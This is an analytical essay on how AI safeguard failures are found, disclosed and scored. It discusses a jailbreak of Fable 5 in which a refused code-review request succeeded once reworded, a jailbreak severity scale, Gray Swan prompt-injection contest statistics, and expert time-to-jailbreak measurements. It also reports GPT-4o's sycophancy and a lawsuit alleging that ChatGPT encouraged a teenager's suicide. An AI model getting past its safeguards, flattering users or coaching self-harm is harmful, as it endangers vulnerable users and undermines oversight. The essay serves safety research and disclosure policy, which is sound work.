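Anthropic gave a copy of Amazon's paper to Katie Moussouris, who created Microsoft's first bug bounty and coauthored the international standards for vulnerability disclosure. In Luta Security's *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense*, she explains that the researchers used open-source code with known vulnerabilities and new code with vulnerabilities they had planted. Fable 5 refused an initial request to review the code but helped when they asked differently. They then used a manual process with several steps to turn its output into scripts for testing patches.

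Moussouris argued that this was ordinary defensive work. Defenders need to find bugs, fix them and check that the fixes work, and an AI model that can't help with that is much less useful to them. She concluded that Anthropic could not meaningfully fix the behavior and that any attempt would weaken the model for defenders.

Anthropic describes the results a little differently, acknowledging in its June 30 post that in one case Fable 5 produced code showing how to exploit a vulnerability. The two accounts may describe the same thing, since a script that tests a patch often has to try the attack the patch should stop.

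The company then gave the same problems to other models. Several less capable ones, including Claude Opus 4.8 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could find the same vulnerabilities. Every model the company tested could produce the exploit demonstration, even Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model from the previous year.

I find this fairly convincing about the outputs in Amazon's report, but less so about what other people could have done with the technique. Officials feared that Fable 5, with its safeguards bypassed, would find bugs that no other model can, and known and planted bugs are a poor test of that. Using the technique on difficult vulnerabilities that weaker models miss would test it directly. Anthropic states that the technique exposed no unique Mythos-level capabilities, but the comparison it describes covers only the vulnerabilities in the report.

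Outsiders can't easily check any of this. Moussouris, who got the paper from Anthropic, believed she was the only outside expert who had read it. Dozens of security experts signed an open letter calling for an end to the controls, but she said her colleagues had not read the paper. The letter is better evidence about the general point, that other models already find bugs and write exploits, than about Amazon's finding.

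### The repair and its price

Anthropic spent about two weeks reviewing the evidence with the government, Amazon and others, and trained a new safety classifier. The classifier blocks the technique in over 99% of cases, and Anthropic expects that answers in the remaining cases won't contain enough detail to help an attacker. On June 26 the government let some US organizations use Mythos 5 again. On June 30 it lifted the export controls on both Mythos 5 and Fable 5, and Fable 5 became publicly available again the next day.

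A 99% block rate alone would not stop a patient attacker. If attempts were independent and exactly 1% got through, someone who tried 69 times would have an even chance of getting through at least once. Anthropic also looks for patterns of misuse, and dozens of blocked attempts from one account are much easier to notice than a single success.

The new classifier flags more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging. Anthropic doesn't say how many more, so it's impossible to tell exactly how much this disrupts legitimate work. In Luta Security's *Fable 5 Is Back, But We're Still Slowing Down Defenders*, Moussouris says she had warned of this outcome. She was wrong that Anthropic could not block the behavior, but apparently right that blocking it would also catch harmless requests. She also points out that most organizations will never qualify for Mythos, so their defenders have to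 use the restricted version.

The benefit of the repair is less clear, because blocked requests go to Opus 4.8, one of the models that could find the same vulnerabilities and produce the same exploit. By Anthropic's own evidence, blocking the cases in Amazon's report barely hindered attackers. The classifier is worthwhile mainly if the technique would also have gotten Fable 5 to do harder tasks that no other model can do.

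Coordinated disclosure is supposed to prevent this kind of rush. Anthropic got 90 minutes, whereas software vendors commonly get 90 days. Amazon did nothing unusual by telling the government, and Barton-Cooper and Gleave want confidentiality agreements to allow researchers to do so. But nobody had agreed beforehand on what kind of finding would justify withdrawing a model that hundreds of millions of people could use.

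### Scoring a jailbreak's severity

Anthropic responded with a draft Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS) scale, which it is developing with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other Glasswing partners. The scale runs from CJS-0 (informational) to CJS-4 (critical). Anthropic scores a jailbreak on four criteria:

- **Capability gain:** how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond the tools they already have.
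- **Breadth:** how many different targets or kinds of attack it works for.
- **Ease of weaponization:** how little effort and skill it takes to turn the technique into a working attack.
- **Discoverability:** how easily an attacker could get hold of the technique.

The sum of the four scores determines the level. If capability gain is zero, scoring stops and the jailbreak gets CJS-0. Reviewers can raise the level, for example if there is no near-term fix, but they can't lower it. *Anthropic widens Fable 5 safeguards & rates jailbreaks* (Mitchell, 2026) reports two of Anthropic's examples. A publicly shared prompt that disables safeguards across many offensive tasks gets CJS-4, while a harmless database attack from common tutorials gets CJS-0.

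Adding the scores makes more sense than it may seem. Anthropic calls the scale "logarithmic in spirit", so suppose each extra point multiplies the risk by some number b. The risk is then proportional to

b^(s1 + s2 + s3 + s4) = b^s1 × b^s2 × b^s3 × b^s4,

where s1 to s4 are the four scores. Adding scores is therefore the same as multiplying the underlying factors, which is reasonable when harm depends on all of them together. This also shows why zero capability gain needs its own rule. A jailbreak that gives an attacker nothing new should have no added risk however easy it is to use, but b^0 is 1, so a zero in the sum doesn't cancel the other factors.

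Here is how I would score Amazon's finding. These scores are mine, not Anthropic's.

| Criterion | Evidence | My score |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | Other models could find the same vulnerabilities and produce the same exploit | 0 |
| Breadth | The technique worked on a number of vulnerabilities | Above 0 |
| Ease of weaponization | The researchers needed a manual process with several steps | Low |
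| Discoverability | Amazon reported it privately, but the requests resembled ordinary defensive work | Uncertain, possibly high |

Capability gain is zero, so the result is CJS-0 and the other rows don't affect it. They would matter if someone showed the technique also finds bugs that other models miss. Moussouris's argument would then partly count against Anthropic, because if any defender might make these requests, an attacker could easily come up with them too.

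The whole result depends on a comparison with other models, and the company whose model is at fault may make that comparison itself. The comparison also takes time, and the scale would have helped on June 12 only if someone could have measured capability gain within hours.

Scores also go out of date. Anthropic gives the example of Log4Shell, a serious vulnerability in widely used software that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that let a model find it before then would have been severe, but today the same jailbreak would get CJS-0 because every scanner detects the vulnerability. As other models catch up with Fable 5, its jailbreaks will become less severe by this measure, even if Anthropic fixes none of them.

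The security company 0DIN uses a different formula, described in its *Jailbreak Evaluation*, to score jailbreaks from 0 to 10. The share of tested developers whose models the jailbreak affects counts for 25% of the score, and the share of tested models it affects counts for 15%. The other 60% depends on how flexible the technique is across subjects and how dangerous the outputs are. A jailbreak that works on just one of ten models and one of five developers can score at most 6.65, even with full marks on the other factors (10 × (0.25 × 0.2 + 0.15 × 0.1 + 0.6)). That makes 0DIN's score useful for deciding how many companies to warn, but I would prefer Anthropic's for deciding whether to take one model offline.

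Anthropic published an early draft of the CJS scale in July. Barton-Cooper and Gleave welcomed it in August and urged other developers to join the work and extend it beyond cybersecurity. Their support for the draft does not mean a government will agree to base its decisions on the score.

Anthropic also opened a HackerOne program for cyber jailbreaks of Fable 5. Its terms are much closer to traditional coordinated disclosure than those of the biology bounty:

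- Anyone can submit a report, without a nondisclosure agreement.
- Researchers can publish once they have coordinated the timing with Anthropic.
- They can report the same jailbreak to other affected developers.

The program doesn't pay, which will probably put off people who would need weeks to find something. Barton-Cooper and Gleave praise its openness but give no figures for reports or fixes, so it is hard to know how well the program works. They think government pressure explains why cyber jailbreaks got an open channel while biological ones did not.

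### What the law requires developers to report

Disclosure by researchers is voluntary, but some laws require developers to tell public authorities about serious incidents. Article 73 of the EU AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems, such as AI used in hiring, to report a serious incident to the authorities of the country where it happened, generally within 15 days of learning about it. The limit is 10 days for a death and 2 days for a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure. Serious incidents also include serious harm to health, property or the environment, and breaches of legal duties that protect fundamental rights.

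The EU has since postponed its rules for high-risk systems to December 2, 2027 and August 2, 2028, as The National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). Article 73 will probably have little effect until those rules apply.

Article 55 covers the most capable general-purpose models, such as those behind the leading chatbots. Their developers must report serious incidents and possible corrective measures to the EU's AI Office "without undue delay", and to national authorities where appropriate. This duty has applied since August 2025, and the European Commission gained the power to enforce it in August 2026.

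California's SB 53, in force since January 1, 2026, requires developers of the largest models to report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they have 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority. Four kinds of incident count:

- Someone gains unauthorized access to a model's weights, alters them or steals them, and this results in death or injury.
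- A catastrophic risk materializes and causes harm.
- A developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury.
- A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

The office also has to give the public a way to report such incidents.

Amazon's finding would probably not have qualified under either law, because nobody had used the technique to cause harm. Even if a researcher sent a developer a universal jailbreak for weapons instructions, these provisions would apparently not require the company to tell anyone until the jailbreak had contributed to harm. Anthropic has promised to notify the US government quickly about significant jailbreaks, but that commitment is voluntary and doesn't bind other developers.

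## How quickly failures are found

The 15-day reporting limits in the EU and California start when a developer learns of an incident. Before that, a failure can go on for weeks without anyone at the company knowing. How long discovery takes depends on how often the failure happens, how many people report it and who is looking for it.

### The wait for a first report

Suppose a failure region produces m failures a day and users report a share r of them. The developer then gets m × r reports a day on average. If reports arrive independently and at a steady rate, the chance that none has arrived after t days is

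P(no report by day t) = exp(−m × r × t).

The average wait is the area under this curve, which is

average wait = 1 / (m × r) days.

In the earlier example, with 50 failures a day and one in 1,000 reported, the average wait is 20 days. About half of such waits would be shorter than 14 days, but 37% would be longer than 20.

If a better report form raised r from one in 1,000 to one in 200, the average wait would fall from 20 days to four. If a repair removes 90% of the failures in a region, the rest take ten times as long to find. Software engineers have known a similar relationship for decades. *Given Enough Eyeballs, All Bugs Are Shallow?* (Maillart and colleagues, 2016) cites work from 1989 in which the time needed to make software reliable is inversely proportional to the failure rate one is willing to accept.

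Common failures are found very quickly. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) forecasts that about 8.6 of every 100,000 conversation turns with GPT-5.6 Sol, the company's flagship model at the time, would violate its harassment policy. On a service with 100 million turns a day, that would be 8,600 violations a day. Even if users reported only one in 1,000, the first report would arrive in less than three hours on average.

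Real reports aren't fully independent. After someone posts a striking example, other users look for more, so a developer may hear nothing for weeks and then get hundreds of reports in a day.

### Why rare failures take so long

A model has many failure regions, and some produce far more reports than others. If region i produces λ_i reports a day, the expected number of regions with at least one report by day t is

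N(t) = Σ (1 − exp(−λ_i × t)), summed over all regions.

The table is an example with assumed numbers. Each row produces one report a day in total, so the 1,000 rarest regions together produce as many reports as the most common one.

| Number of regions | Reports a day from each | Found by day 10 | Found by day 100 | Found by day 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 10 | 0.1 | 6 | 10 | 10 |
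| 100 | 0.01 | 10 | 63 | 100 |
| 1,000 | 0.001 | 10 | 95 | 632 |
| **1,111 in total** | | **27** | **169** | **743** |

The developer learns of nearly three new regions a day during the first ten days, but only about 0.6 a day between day 100 and day 1,000. Users still send as many reports, but a growing share are about regions the developer already knows. After almost three years, a third of the regions still have no report. Hundreds of rare faults remain, but a developer who saw new findings slow down like this might conclude that the model was nearly free of faults.

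Ecologists have the same problem when they count species, because a few common ones fill their first samples and the rare ones take years to find. Böhme's *STADS* (2018), short for "Software Testing and Analysis as Discovery of Species", applies their methods to software. It treats each test input as a trapped animal and each kind of program behavior as a species. Böhme suggests that software can be seen as having many very rare species. Language models are probably at least as varied, since people can type anything into them.

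### Will the next report show something new?

Nobody knows the true rates λ_i, so a developer can't calculate N(t) directly. But it can estimate the chance that the next report will reveal a new flaw. *Assurances in Software Testing* (2018) calls the equivalent for test inputs the *discovery probability*, and estimates it with a method named after the mathematicians I. J. Good and Alan Turing:

P(next report is new) ≈ f1 / n,

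where n is the number of reports so far and f1 is the number of flaws that appear in exactly one of them.

Suppose a developer has 200 reports, and 40 flaws appear in only one report each. The Good–Turing estimate is 40/200, so about 20% of the next reports should reveal a new flaw. If ten reports arrive a day, the developer should see roughly two new flaws a day for now.

The estimate works because flaws with a single report are a good guide to flaws with none. By day t, the expected number of flaws with exactly one report is Σ λ_i × t × exp(−λ_i × t), and the expected number of reports is t × Σ λ_i. Dividing one by the other gives

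Σ λ_i × exp(−λ_i × t) / Σ λ_i,

which is the share of incoming reports that come from regions nobody has reported yet. In the table's example, the developer would have about 400 reports by day 100, and about 127 flaws would appear exactly once. The estimate is therefore 32%, which matches the true share.

The developer can't tell from this estimate how many flaws remain, because a 20% chance of finding a new one could come from ten moderately rare flaws or from thousands of extremely rare ones. The estimate also gives a rude answer the same weight as a working jailbreak for weapons instructions, though a developer could count serious reports separately.

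The estimate can be badly wrong if duplicates go unreported. Many bounties pay only the first person to report a flaw, so someone who rediscovers a known one has little reason to write it up. If nobody reported duplicates, 200 reports would describe 200 different flaws, and the estimate would be 100% regardless of how many flaws were left. Reviewers can cause the same error by filing two versions of one jailbreak as separate flaws.

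The estimate also assumes that future reports will come from the same mix of inputs as past ones. But people looking for jailbreaks copy what works, which produces many duplicates and makes the estimate too low. Then somebody discovers a new technique, and many new flaws turn up at once. *STADS* describes a similar problem with testing tools that learn from their earlier results, which can lead to "sudden surges in species discovered".

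A model update can also remove some failure regions and create others. Reports about last month's version may therefore reveal little about the current one, so the developer should count reports for each version separately. Report counts miss failures that users don't notice, such as most cases of calculator hacking.

### More people or more hours?

A developer can search more for failures by having the same people work longer or by bringing in new people. The choice matters because people differ a lot in what they think to try. If everyone were equally likely to find a given failure, only the total number of hours would matter.

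Suppose that only one person in ten has the background to find a certain failure, and that such a person finds it once per 100 hours on average. Everyone else would never find it.

- One randomly chosen person who searches for 1,000 hours has about a 10% chance of finding it.
- A group of 100 people who search for ten hours each has about a 62% chance, because on average ten of them have the right background.

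Both options take 1,000 hours. This is a good argument for recruiting new searchers once the current ones have stopped finding much. Maillart and colleagues describe bug bounties as one way to gather a larger crowd, but note that other researchers have questioned how efficient bounties are. A larger crowd helps less when each person needs a long time to learn the system, since someone who needs 20 hours of practice will find nothing in ten.

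Gray Swan runs jailbreak contests, and Kahn reports that the best performer on its original platform was a lawyer from Melbourne. Newer contests involve AI agents, which take more technical skill to attack. Matt Fredrikson, Gray Swan's chief executive, told Kahn that fewer people are now both able and willing to do so.

### 1.8 million attacks in a month

*Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (Zou et al., 2025) reports the results of a Gray Swan contest that ran from March 8 to April 6, 2025. Almost 2,000 people competed for a $171,800 prize pool by attacking AI agents built on 22 models from companies including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta. The agents had simulated tools and worked in 44 realistic scenarios. Participants tried to make them leak private data, take forbidden actions or break other rules.

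Participants made about 1.8 million attempts, and over 62,000 succeeded, or roughly one in 29. Every model broke its rules repeatedly in every kind of misbehavior tested. Attacks that hid instructions in material the agent read succeeded in 27.1% of sessions, compared with 5.7% for attacks typed directly into the chat. These shares are higher than one in 29 because they count sessions, which could each include many attempts.

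The contest therefore averaged about 2,000 successful attacks a day. The total counts successful attacks rather than distinct flaws, and some attacks were close variations of the same template. One template, with small changes, worked for 58% of the misbehaviors on Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash and 33% on Meta's Llama 3.3 70B.

Attacks also transferred between models. Those that worked on the more robust models tended to work on the weaker ones, and models from the same developer often had similar weaknesses. Zou and colleagues tried 4,700 successful attacks on 19 models, including two that had not been in the contest, Gemini 2.5 Pro and o4-mini. A single attempt per misbehavior produced between 20% and 60% of the misbehaviors, depending on the model, and ten attempts produced close to 100% on most models.

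These percentages would be far too high as estimates of how easy it is to find a new attack, because the researchers kept only attacks that already worked on some model. They do show how fast an attacker can reuse an existing attack. If a new model shares a weakness with an older one, people may find it within minutes of release by trying what worked before. A developer can try the same attacks before release.

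Gray Swan relaunched its platform in October 2026 with a contest on hidden instructions, sponsored by Anthropic, Meta, Google DeepMind and Reflection AI. It released new scenarios every week through November 2. Kahn covered the launch before there were results to compare with those from 2025. Fredrikson said that in the first contest, in 2024, participants often broke open models from Chinese labs within minutes and usually broke models from companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic within about a day. He said that models have become substantially more robust since then. The platform's community has about 15,000 members, but he said it would be shrinking if Gray Swan had not worked hard to keep people involved.

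### How many hours experts need

The UK AI Security Institute, a government research body, measures how long its experts need to break a model's safeguards. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report* compares two leading systems released six months apart in 2024 and 2025. An expert needed 10 minutes to find a universal jailbreak for biological misuse in the earlier system and over seven hours, about 40 times as long, in the later one.

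Part of this difference arose because the experts could break the earlier system with a publicly known weakness but needed a new technique for the later one. The comparison is still informative, since real attackers can also look up known weaknesses, but it involves only two systems and one kind of harm.

The institute found a universal jailbreak for every system it had tested, and progress on defenses was very uneven. *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk by an institute researcher (Davies, 2025), reports that finding a jailbreak took about five hours for biological misuse and 10 minutes for other harmful content. Models that anyone can download were about 15 times easier to break than closed ones. More capable models were not reliably harder to break. In the Gray Swan data, differences in capability accounted for only about 10% of the variation in robustness (R² = 0.097). The institute attributes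 most of the differences in robustness to how much work developers put into their defenses.

The institute's experts also tested a newer model, GPT-5.6, over several rounds before its release in July 2026, and found universal jailbreaks for cyberattacks in every round. OpenAI says the testers "often" needed only hours, and that some jailbreaks let the model carry out long tasks such as developing exploits.

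Unlike ordinary attackers, the GPT-5.6 testers could read the reasoning of the model that monitored conversations, see the exact wording of its policy, and learn immediately what the classifiers had flagged. Someone without this information would probably need much longer. The recent tests therefore don't show whether safeguards have become harder or easier to break since the seven-hour result.

People spent 3,700 hours on Anthropic's public demo, over 500 times the institute's seven hours, and found one clear universal jailbreak. The two tests used different systems and definitions of success, so the ratio is only a rough guide, but it fits the idea that who is searching matters more than how long they search.

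OpenAI used over 700,000 hours of computing time on graphics processors, the chips that run AI models, to search automatically for universal jailbreaks of GPT-5.6. The best jailbreak it found succeeded on 10% of a set of cybersecurity tasks at first and on none after OpenAI strengthened the safeguards. The UK experts still found other universal jailbreaks within hours and expected further testing to find more.

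*Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), by the research organization FAR.AI, measures effort by estimating what an attacker would have to pay to reliably get a model's help with chemical, biological or cyber attacks. The estimate was less than $300 each for Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, while Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol withstood FAR.AI's attacks. But the UK testers, who had better access, did get past GPT-5.6's safeguards, so withstanding FAR.AI's attacks doesn't show that a model's safeguards can't be broken.

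In September, OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5% of requests in its cyber jailbreak tests, up from 59% for the older GPT-5.6 Sol. If attempts were independent, an attacker would need about 12 on average to get one past Astra's refusals, compared with two or three for Sol. That is a real improvement, but these attempt counts can't be converted into hours of expert work, because a skilled attacker learns from each refusal and must also get past the classifiers.

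Expert hours count time spent working, so the delay in days depends on how many people are searching and how much time each one spends. If a jailbreak takes seven expert hours on average, ten experts who each spend an hour a day on it would find it in less than a day. An equally skilled hobbyist working alone for one hour a week would take about seven weeks.

### Elapsed times by channel

Three dates matter for each failure: when someone first finds it, when the developer learns of it and when the developer fixes it. Developers often publish only the last. According to the law firm Burges Salmon, OpenAI took one business day to fix two flaws in ChatGPT Agent that CAISI, a US government testing body, had found. Under certain conditions, the flaws could let an attacker control a user's session remotely and impersonate the user. Readers can't tell from the speed of the fix how long the flaws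 had existed or whether anyone else had found them.

Four private testing organizations got access to GPT-5.6 on June 3, 2026, and OpenAI says it dealt with all of their findings before launch on July 9. Each fix therefore took at most 36 days, and many probably took much less.

The table below lists the main cases with at least one known date, plus one report that apparently went unanswered. It probably makes discovery look faster than it usually is, because well-documented cases tend to have caused a public dispute or come from an organized test. A rare failure that users had encountered for a year without reporting would not appear in it.

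| Channel and case | First discovery | Developer learns of it | Fix |
|---|---|---|---|
| User reports: GPT-4o's sycophancy, April 2025 | Unknown; some testers sensed a problem before launch | About 3 days after the rollout began | First change after about 3 days, full rollback after about 5 |
| Bounty: Anthropic's public demo, February 2025 | Sixth or seventh day | Unknown, but probably very soon, since Anthropic's own system graded the answers | None during the demo; later date unknown |
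| Jailbreak communities: prompts shared in 2022 and 2023 | Unknown | Unknown; prompts took 23 days on average to spread from Reddit or Discord to websites | Unknown; one highly effective prompt had been online for over 240 days |
| Jailbreak communities: Pliny and Claude Fable 5, June 2026 | Within 48 hours of release | Exact time unknown, but the post was public | Unknown; Anthropic denies that its safety systems failed |
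| Outside disclosure: Amazon and Claude Fable 5, June 2026 | Within 2 days of release | Exact day unknown, at most 3 days after release | New classifier in place by the return to public use, 22 days after release |
| Outside disclosure: universal jailbreak reported to SpaceXAI, October 2025 | Unknown | Unknown; the researcher got only an automated reply | Unknown |
| Government testing: UK institute and GPT-5.6, 2026 | Often within hours of starting work | During testing; exact times unknown | OpenAI worked on the reported jailbreaks before launch; time for each unknown |
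| Government testing: CAISI and ChatGPT Agent | Unknown | Unknown | Within one business day |

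## Whose failures go unreported

Most of the failures with known dates were found by people looking for them or affected millions of users in the same week. Others can continue for months because the people they affect don't recognize them, don't want to talk about them or have nobody to tell. Developers can estimate how many failures they have missed by comparing the failures found through two channels. They can also search their own logs, but this gives users less privacy.

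### Where reports get lost

Some groups of users have almost no chance of noticing a failure, reporting it or reaching someone who can act on it.

People often ask chatbots about things they can't check themselves. Besides the rated conversations described earlier, *Who's in Charge?* analyzed 1.5 million Claude conversations from one week in December 2025. In about one in 2,100, the user showed signs of having adopted a false belief, and most of these users went on believing it. At that rate, 100 million daily conversations would include about 48,000 such cases. The true number is probably higher, because the analysis could detect a case only if the signs appeared in the same conversation.

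Training doesn't fully solve this problem. *Under-Reporting of Adverse Drug Reactions in Finland and Healthcare Professionals' Perspectives* surveyed 55 health professionals who had never reported a side effect. Forty-three said they would have reported one if they had recognized it. Some may never have seen a side effect, but others probably saw one and mistook it for something else.

Some people recognize a failure but don't report it. *Who's in Charge?* found a moderate or severe potential to distort the user's beliefs, values or actions in about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, about 5% of those about health, and below 1% of those about software development. A thumbs-down sends the developer the whole conversation, so someone who has described their marriage or illness at length has a good reason not to press it. This probably deters many people, though the study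 didn't measure it.

Language also affects which failures are found and reported. In *Clio*, Tamkin, McCain and colleagues (2024) found that Japanese and Chinese conversations with Claude were more likely than others to discuss elder care. Testers who work only in English might not think to try such questions. Languages with little traffic also produce few reports. In the earlier example, 50 failures a day led to one report every 20 days. If the same failure affected only a language with 1% of the traffic, the average wait would be 2,000 days, or more than five years. Drug safety has a similar gap between regions. According to *Hospital Pharmacists' Perspectives on Adverse Drug Reaction Reporting*, most high-income countries have made substantial progress in building formal monitoring systems, while developing countries remain at a disadvantage.

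Other people would report a failure but don't know how. *Adverse Drug Reaction Reporting in Ethiopia* (Hailu and Mohammed, 2020) reviewed 13 studies and found that about a third of health professionals did not know how to report a drug reaction. Ordinary chatbot users have no professional training in reporting, and they may have to choose between a rating button, a support ticket and several specialized forms.

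A report can also go to the wrong company. If a shop builds its customer service chatbot on Claude, a customer who gets a bad answer will probably complain to the shop. Anthropic may not find the failure in its logs either. Tamkin and colleagues left all business customers out of their published results. Anthropic's internal safety analyses do include some traffic from businesses that build on its models, but exclude certain accounts, such as those of trusted organizations with "zero retention" agreements.

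When people download a model and run it on their own computers, the developer usually has no logs and no rating button. Someone else may also have modified the model, so it can be unclear who should fix it. OLMo, the open model at the DEF CON bounty, was an exception because its developer's staff spent two days there reviewing reports.

Bug bounties don't fill these gaps, because their rules exclude most everyday failures. Even at DEF CON, where the rules were much broader, most participants tried to get past the model's guardrails.

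### Failures in very long conversations

Several of these obstacles can affect the same person. Someone in a mental health crisis may talk to a chatbot for months, see its answers as support and tell nobody else. The developer might then learn of a failure only from the person's family.

On August 26, 2025, Matthew and Maria Raine sued OpenAI over the death of their 16-year-old son, Adam, who had died by suicide on April 11. Lubin (2025) reports in *A California teen died by suicide. His family says AI coached him* that his parents had not known he had been discussing suicide with ChatGPT for months. The New York Times and NBC News broke the news of the lawsuit 137 days after Adam's death. The suit was the first of its kind against OpenAI, according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* (2025), but another family had filed a similar suit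 against the chatbot company Character.AI the previous fall.

The Raines allege that ChatGPT encouraged their son's dependence on it and helped him plan his death. *Breaking Down the Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (Hendrix, 2025) summarizes their evidence from his chat logs. The Raines say OpenAI's own systems flagged 377 of his messages for self-harm, 181 of them with over 50% confidence and 23 with over 90%. The number of flagged messages rose from two or three a week in December 2024 to more than 20 a week by April 2025.

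If these figures are right, OpenAI's software had detected the danger months before the lawsuit, but the warnings did not lead to an effective response. On the day of the lawsuit, OpenAI said it sent conversations to human reviewers when users were planning to harm other people. It did not describe a similar process for self-harm, and it was not referring those cases to the police, out of respect for users' privacy.

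The family also argues that OpenAI tested GPT-4o's safety almost entirely with single prompts. They infer this from a later OpenAI document about GPT-5, so it remains an allegation. Such tests could miss the problem. A safeguard that fails on one risky message in 1,000, independently each time, would pass 99.9% of single-prompt tests. But the chance of at least one failure would be about 1% in a conversation with ten risky messages, and 63% in one with 1,000. The risk would be even higher if the safeguard weakened as the conversation went on.

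OpenAI acknowledged in *Helping people when they need it most* (2025), published the same day as the lawsuit, that its safeguards "can sometimes be less reliable in long interactions" because parts of the model's safety training may degrade. For example, ChatGPT might correctly suggest a suicide hotline at first, but after many messages give an answer that goes against its safeguards. OpenAI said it had learned this "over time", so it apparently knew before the lawsuit, but it didn't give a date.

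OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (October 27, 2025) estimated how many people show signs of a crisis or of unhealthy attachment. The Australian Psychological Society converted the first two shares in the table into numbers of people, based on ChatGPT's 800 million weekly users. The same calculation gives the third number.

| Possible sign | Share of weekly users | Number of people | Share of messages |
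|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 560,000 | 0.01% |
| Suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 1.2 million | 0.05%, including implicit signs and suicidal thoughts |
| Heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 1.2 million | 0.03% |

The categories overlap, so adding them up would count some people twice. The figures cover conversations of any length, including those in which ChatGPT responded well, so they don't measure how common very long conversations are or how often safeguards fail in them.

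OpenAI reported that its latest models stayed over 95% reliable in a set of long test conversations. It chose these conversations because they were likely to cause failures, so multiplying a 5% failure rate by 1.2 million people would not give a meaningful estimate of real harm.

Signs this rare are also hard to count. Suppose one message in 2,000 (the 0.05% in the table) contains signs of suicidal thinking, and a detector catches 90% of these messages but wrongly flags one in 1,000 of the others. In a million messages, it would flag 450 real cases and about 1,000 false ones. Raising the detector's threshold would remove many false alarms but miss more people in danger. OpenAI acknowledges this trade-off and warns that its estimates may change significantly.

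### What drug safety has measured

Medicine has much better data on unreported harm. Hazell and Shakir (2006), in *Under-reporting of adverse drug reactions*, reviewed 37 studies from 12 countries. Each study used intensive monitoring to find harmful drug reactions, then checked how many had reached the official reporting system. In the median study, 94% had not, and the middle half of the results ranged from 82% to 98%.

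Serious reactions were not reliably reported either. In general practice, the median share of cases that went unreported was 95% for all reactions and 80% for more serious ones, but in hospitals it was 95% even for serious reactions. *Adverse drug reaction management in hospital settings* cites a Canadian study of 674 cases of toxic epidermal necrolysis, a life-threatening skin reaction. Only 4% of them reached the national monitoring program. Reporting can be much higher, as at one Australian center where staff had reported 71.6% of severe skin reactions to drugs.

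The 94% figure is good evidence that voluntary reports can miss most serious harm, even with an official system to receive them. It doesn't show what share of AI failures go unreported. Health professionals know that drugs have side effects and can examine the patient, while a chatbot user may have no reason to suspect an answer. This suggests that AI users report an even smaller share. But pressing a feedback button is easier than filling in a medical form, and an AI developer often has a record of the whole conversation, while a drug company has no comparable record of what happened to each patient.

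### Failures that make the news

The AI Incident Database collects public reports of harm involving AI. McGregor and colleagues cite two of its entries, both about lawyers who cited invented cases in court filings. Judges and opposing lawyers can check citations, whereas nobody routinely checks the advice a chatbot gives someone at home. Court filings are also often public, so journalists can easily find and confirm such stories.

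Databases built from news stories reflect what journalists choose to cover. Suppose 20 court filings cite invented cases, and half make the news. Suppose also that 100,000 answers about welfare benefits are wrong, and one in 50,000 makes the news. The database would contain ten entries about court filings and two about benefits. The court filings would look five times as common as the wrong answers about benefits, although they were 5,000 times rarer.

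The long-conversation failures became widely known in a similar way. The Raines had the chat logs, found lawyers and were willing to make a painful story public. A family without access to the logs might never learn what the chatbot had told their child. The database is still useful for finding kinds of failure to test for, since one documented case can reveal a problem nobody had considered.

### Estimating how many flaws nobody found

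*Capture–recapture* estimates an unknown total from the overlap between two samples, as in the earlier comparison of jailbreak tactics in two sets of chat logs. If two channels find flaws independently, then

estimated total = (flaws found by A × flaws found by B) / flaws found by both.

Suppose channel A finds 60 flaws and channel B finds 40, 12 of them also found by A. A has then found 30% of B's flaws. If A has also found 30% of all flaws, the total is 60/0.3, or 200. Together the channels have found 60 + 40 − 12 = 88 different flaws, so neither has found the other 112.

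Real channels are rarely independent. A hypothetical model has 200 flaws, half of them jailbreaks and half everyday errors. Channel A, a bug bounty, finds 50 of the jailbreaks and 10 of the everyday errors. Channel B finds 40 flaws, in a mix that depends on who uses it.

| What channel B finds | Expected overlap with A | Estimated total | True total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 jailbreaks and 20 everyday errors | 12 | 200 | 200 |
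| 35 jailbreaks and 5 everyday errors | 18 | 133 | 200 |
| 5 jailbreaks and 35 everyday errors | 6 | 400 | 200 |

In the second row, channel B could be a jailbreak forum. Its members look for the same flaws as the bounty hunters, so the overlap is large and the estimate is too low. The developer would think 51 flaws remained unfound, when there were 118. In the third row, channel B could be ordinary users' reports. Users and bounty hunters notice different things, so the overlap is small and the estimate is twice the true total.

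More generally, let a_i and b_i be the chances that channels A and B find flaw i. With N flaws in total, the estimate is roughly

N × (average of a_i × average of b_i) / average of (a_i × b_i).

The estimate is below N if both channels tend to find the same flaws, because the average of the products is then larger than the product of the averages. If they tend to find different flaws, the inequality reverses and the estimate is above N.

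Chance can also shift the estimate when the overlap is small. With 8 shared flaws instead of 12, the estimate would be 300, and with 16 it would be 150. Filing duplicates as separate flaws also reduces the overlap and raises the estimate.

The biggest problem is that the estimate leaves out flaws neither channel can reach. If the model had another 300 flaws that appeared only in business products whose logs the developer never sees, neither channel would find them. The estimate in the first row would still be 200, but the true total would be 500. Capture–recapture is therefore most useful for showing that many flaws remain, and a low estimate is only weak evidence that few do.

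### Checking a random sample of conversations

A developer can avoid much of this bias by checking a random sample of real conversations, whether or not anyone complained. Suppose it audits a million conversations and finds 500 failures, of which users had reported five. The reporting rate is then about 1%, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 0.3% to 2.3%. The estimate is valid even if users report some kinds of failure much more often than others, as long as the audit can recognize every kind.

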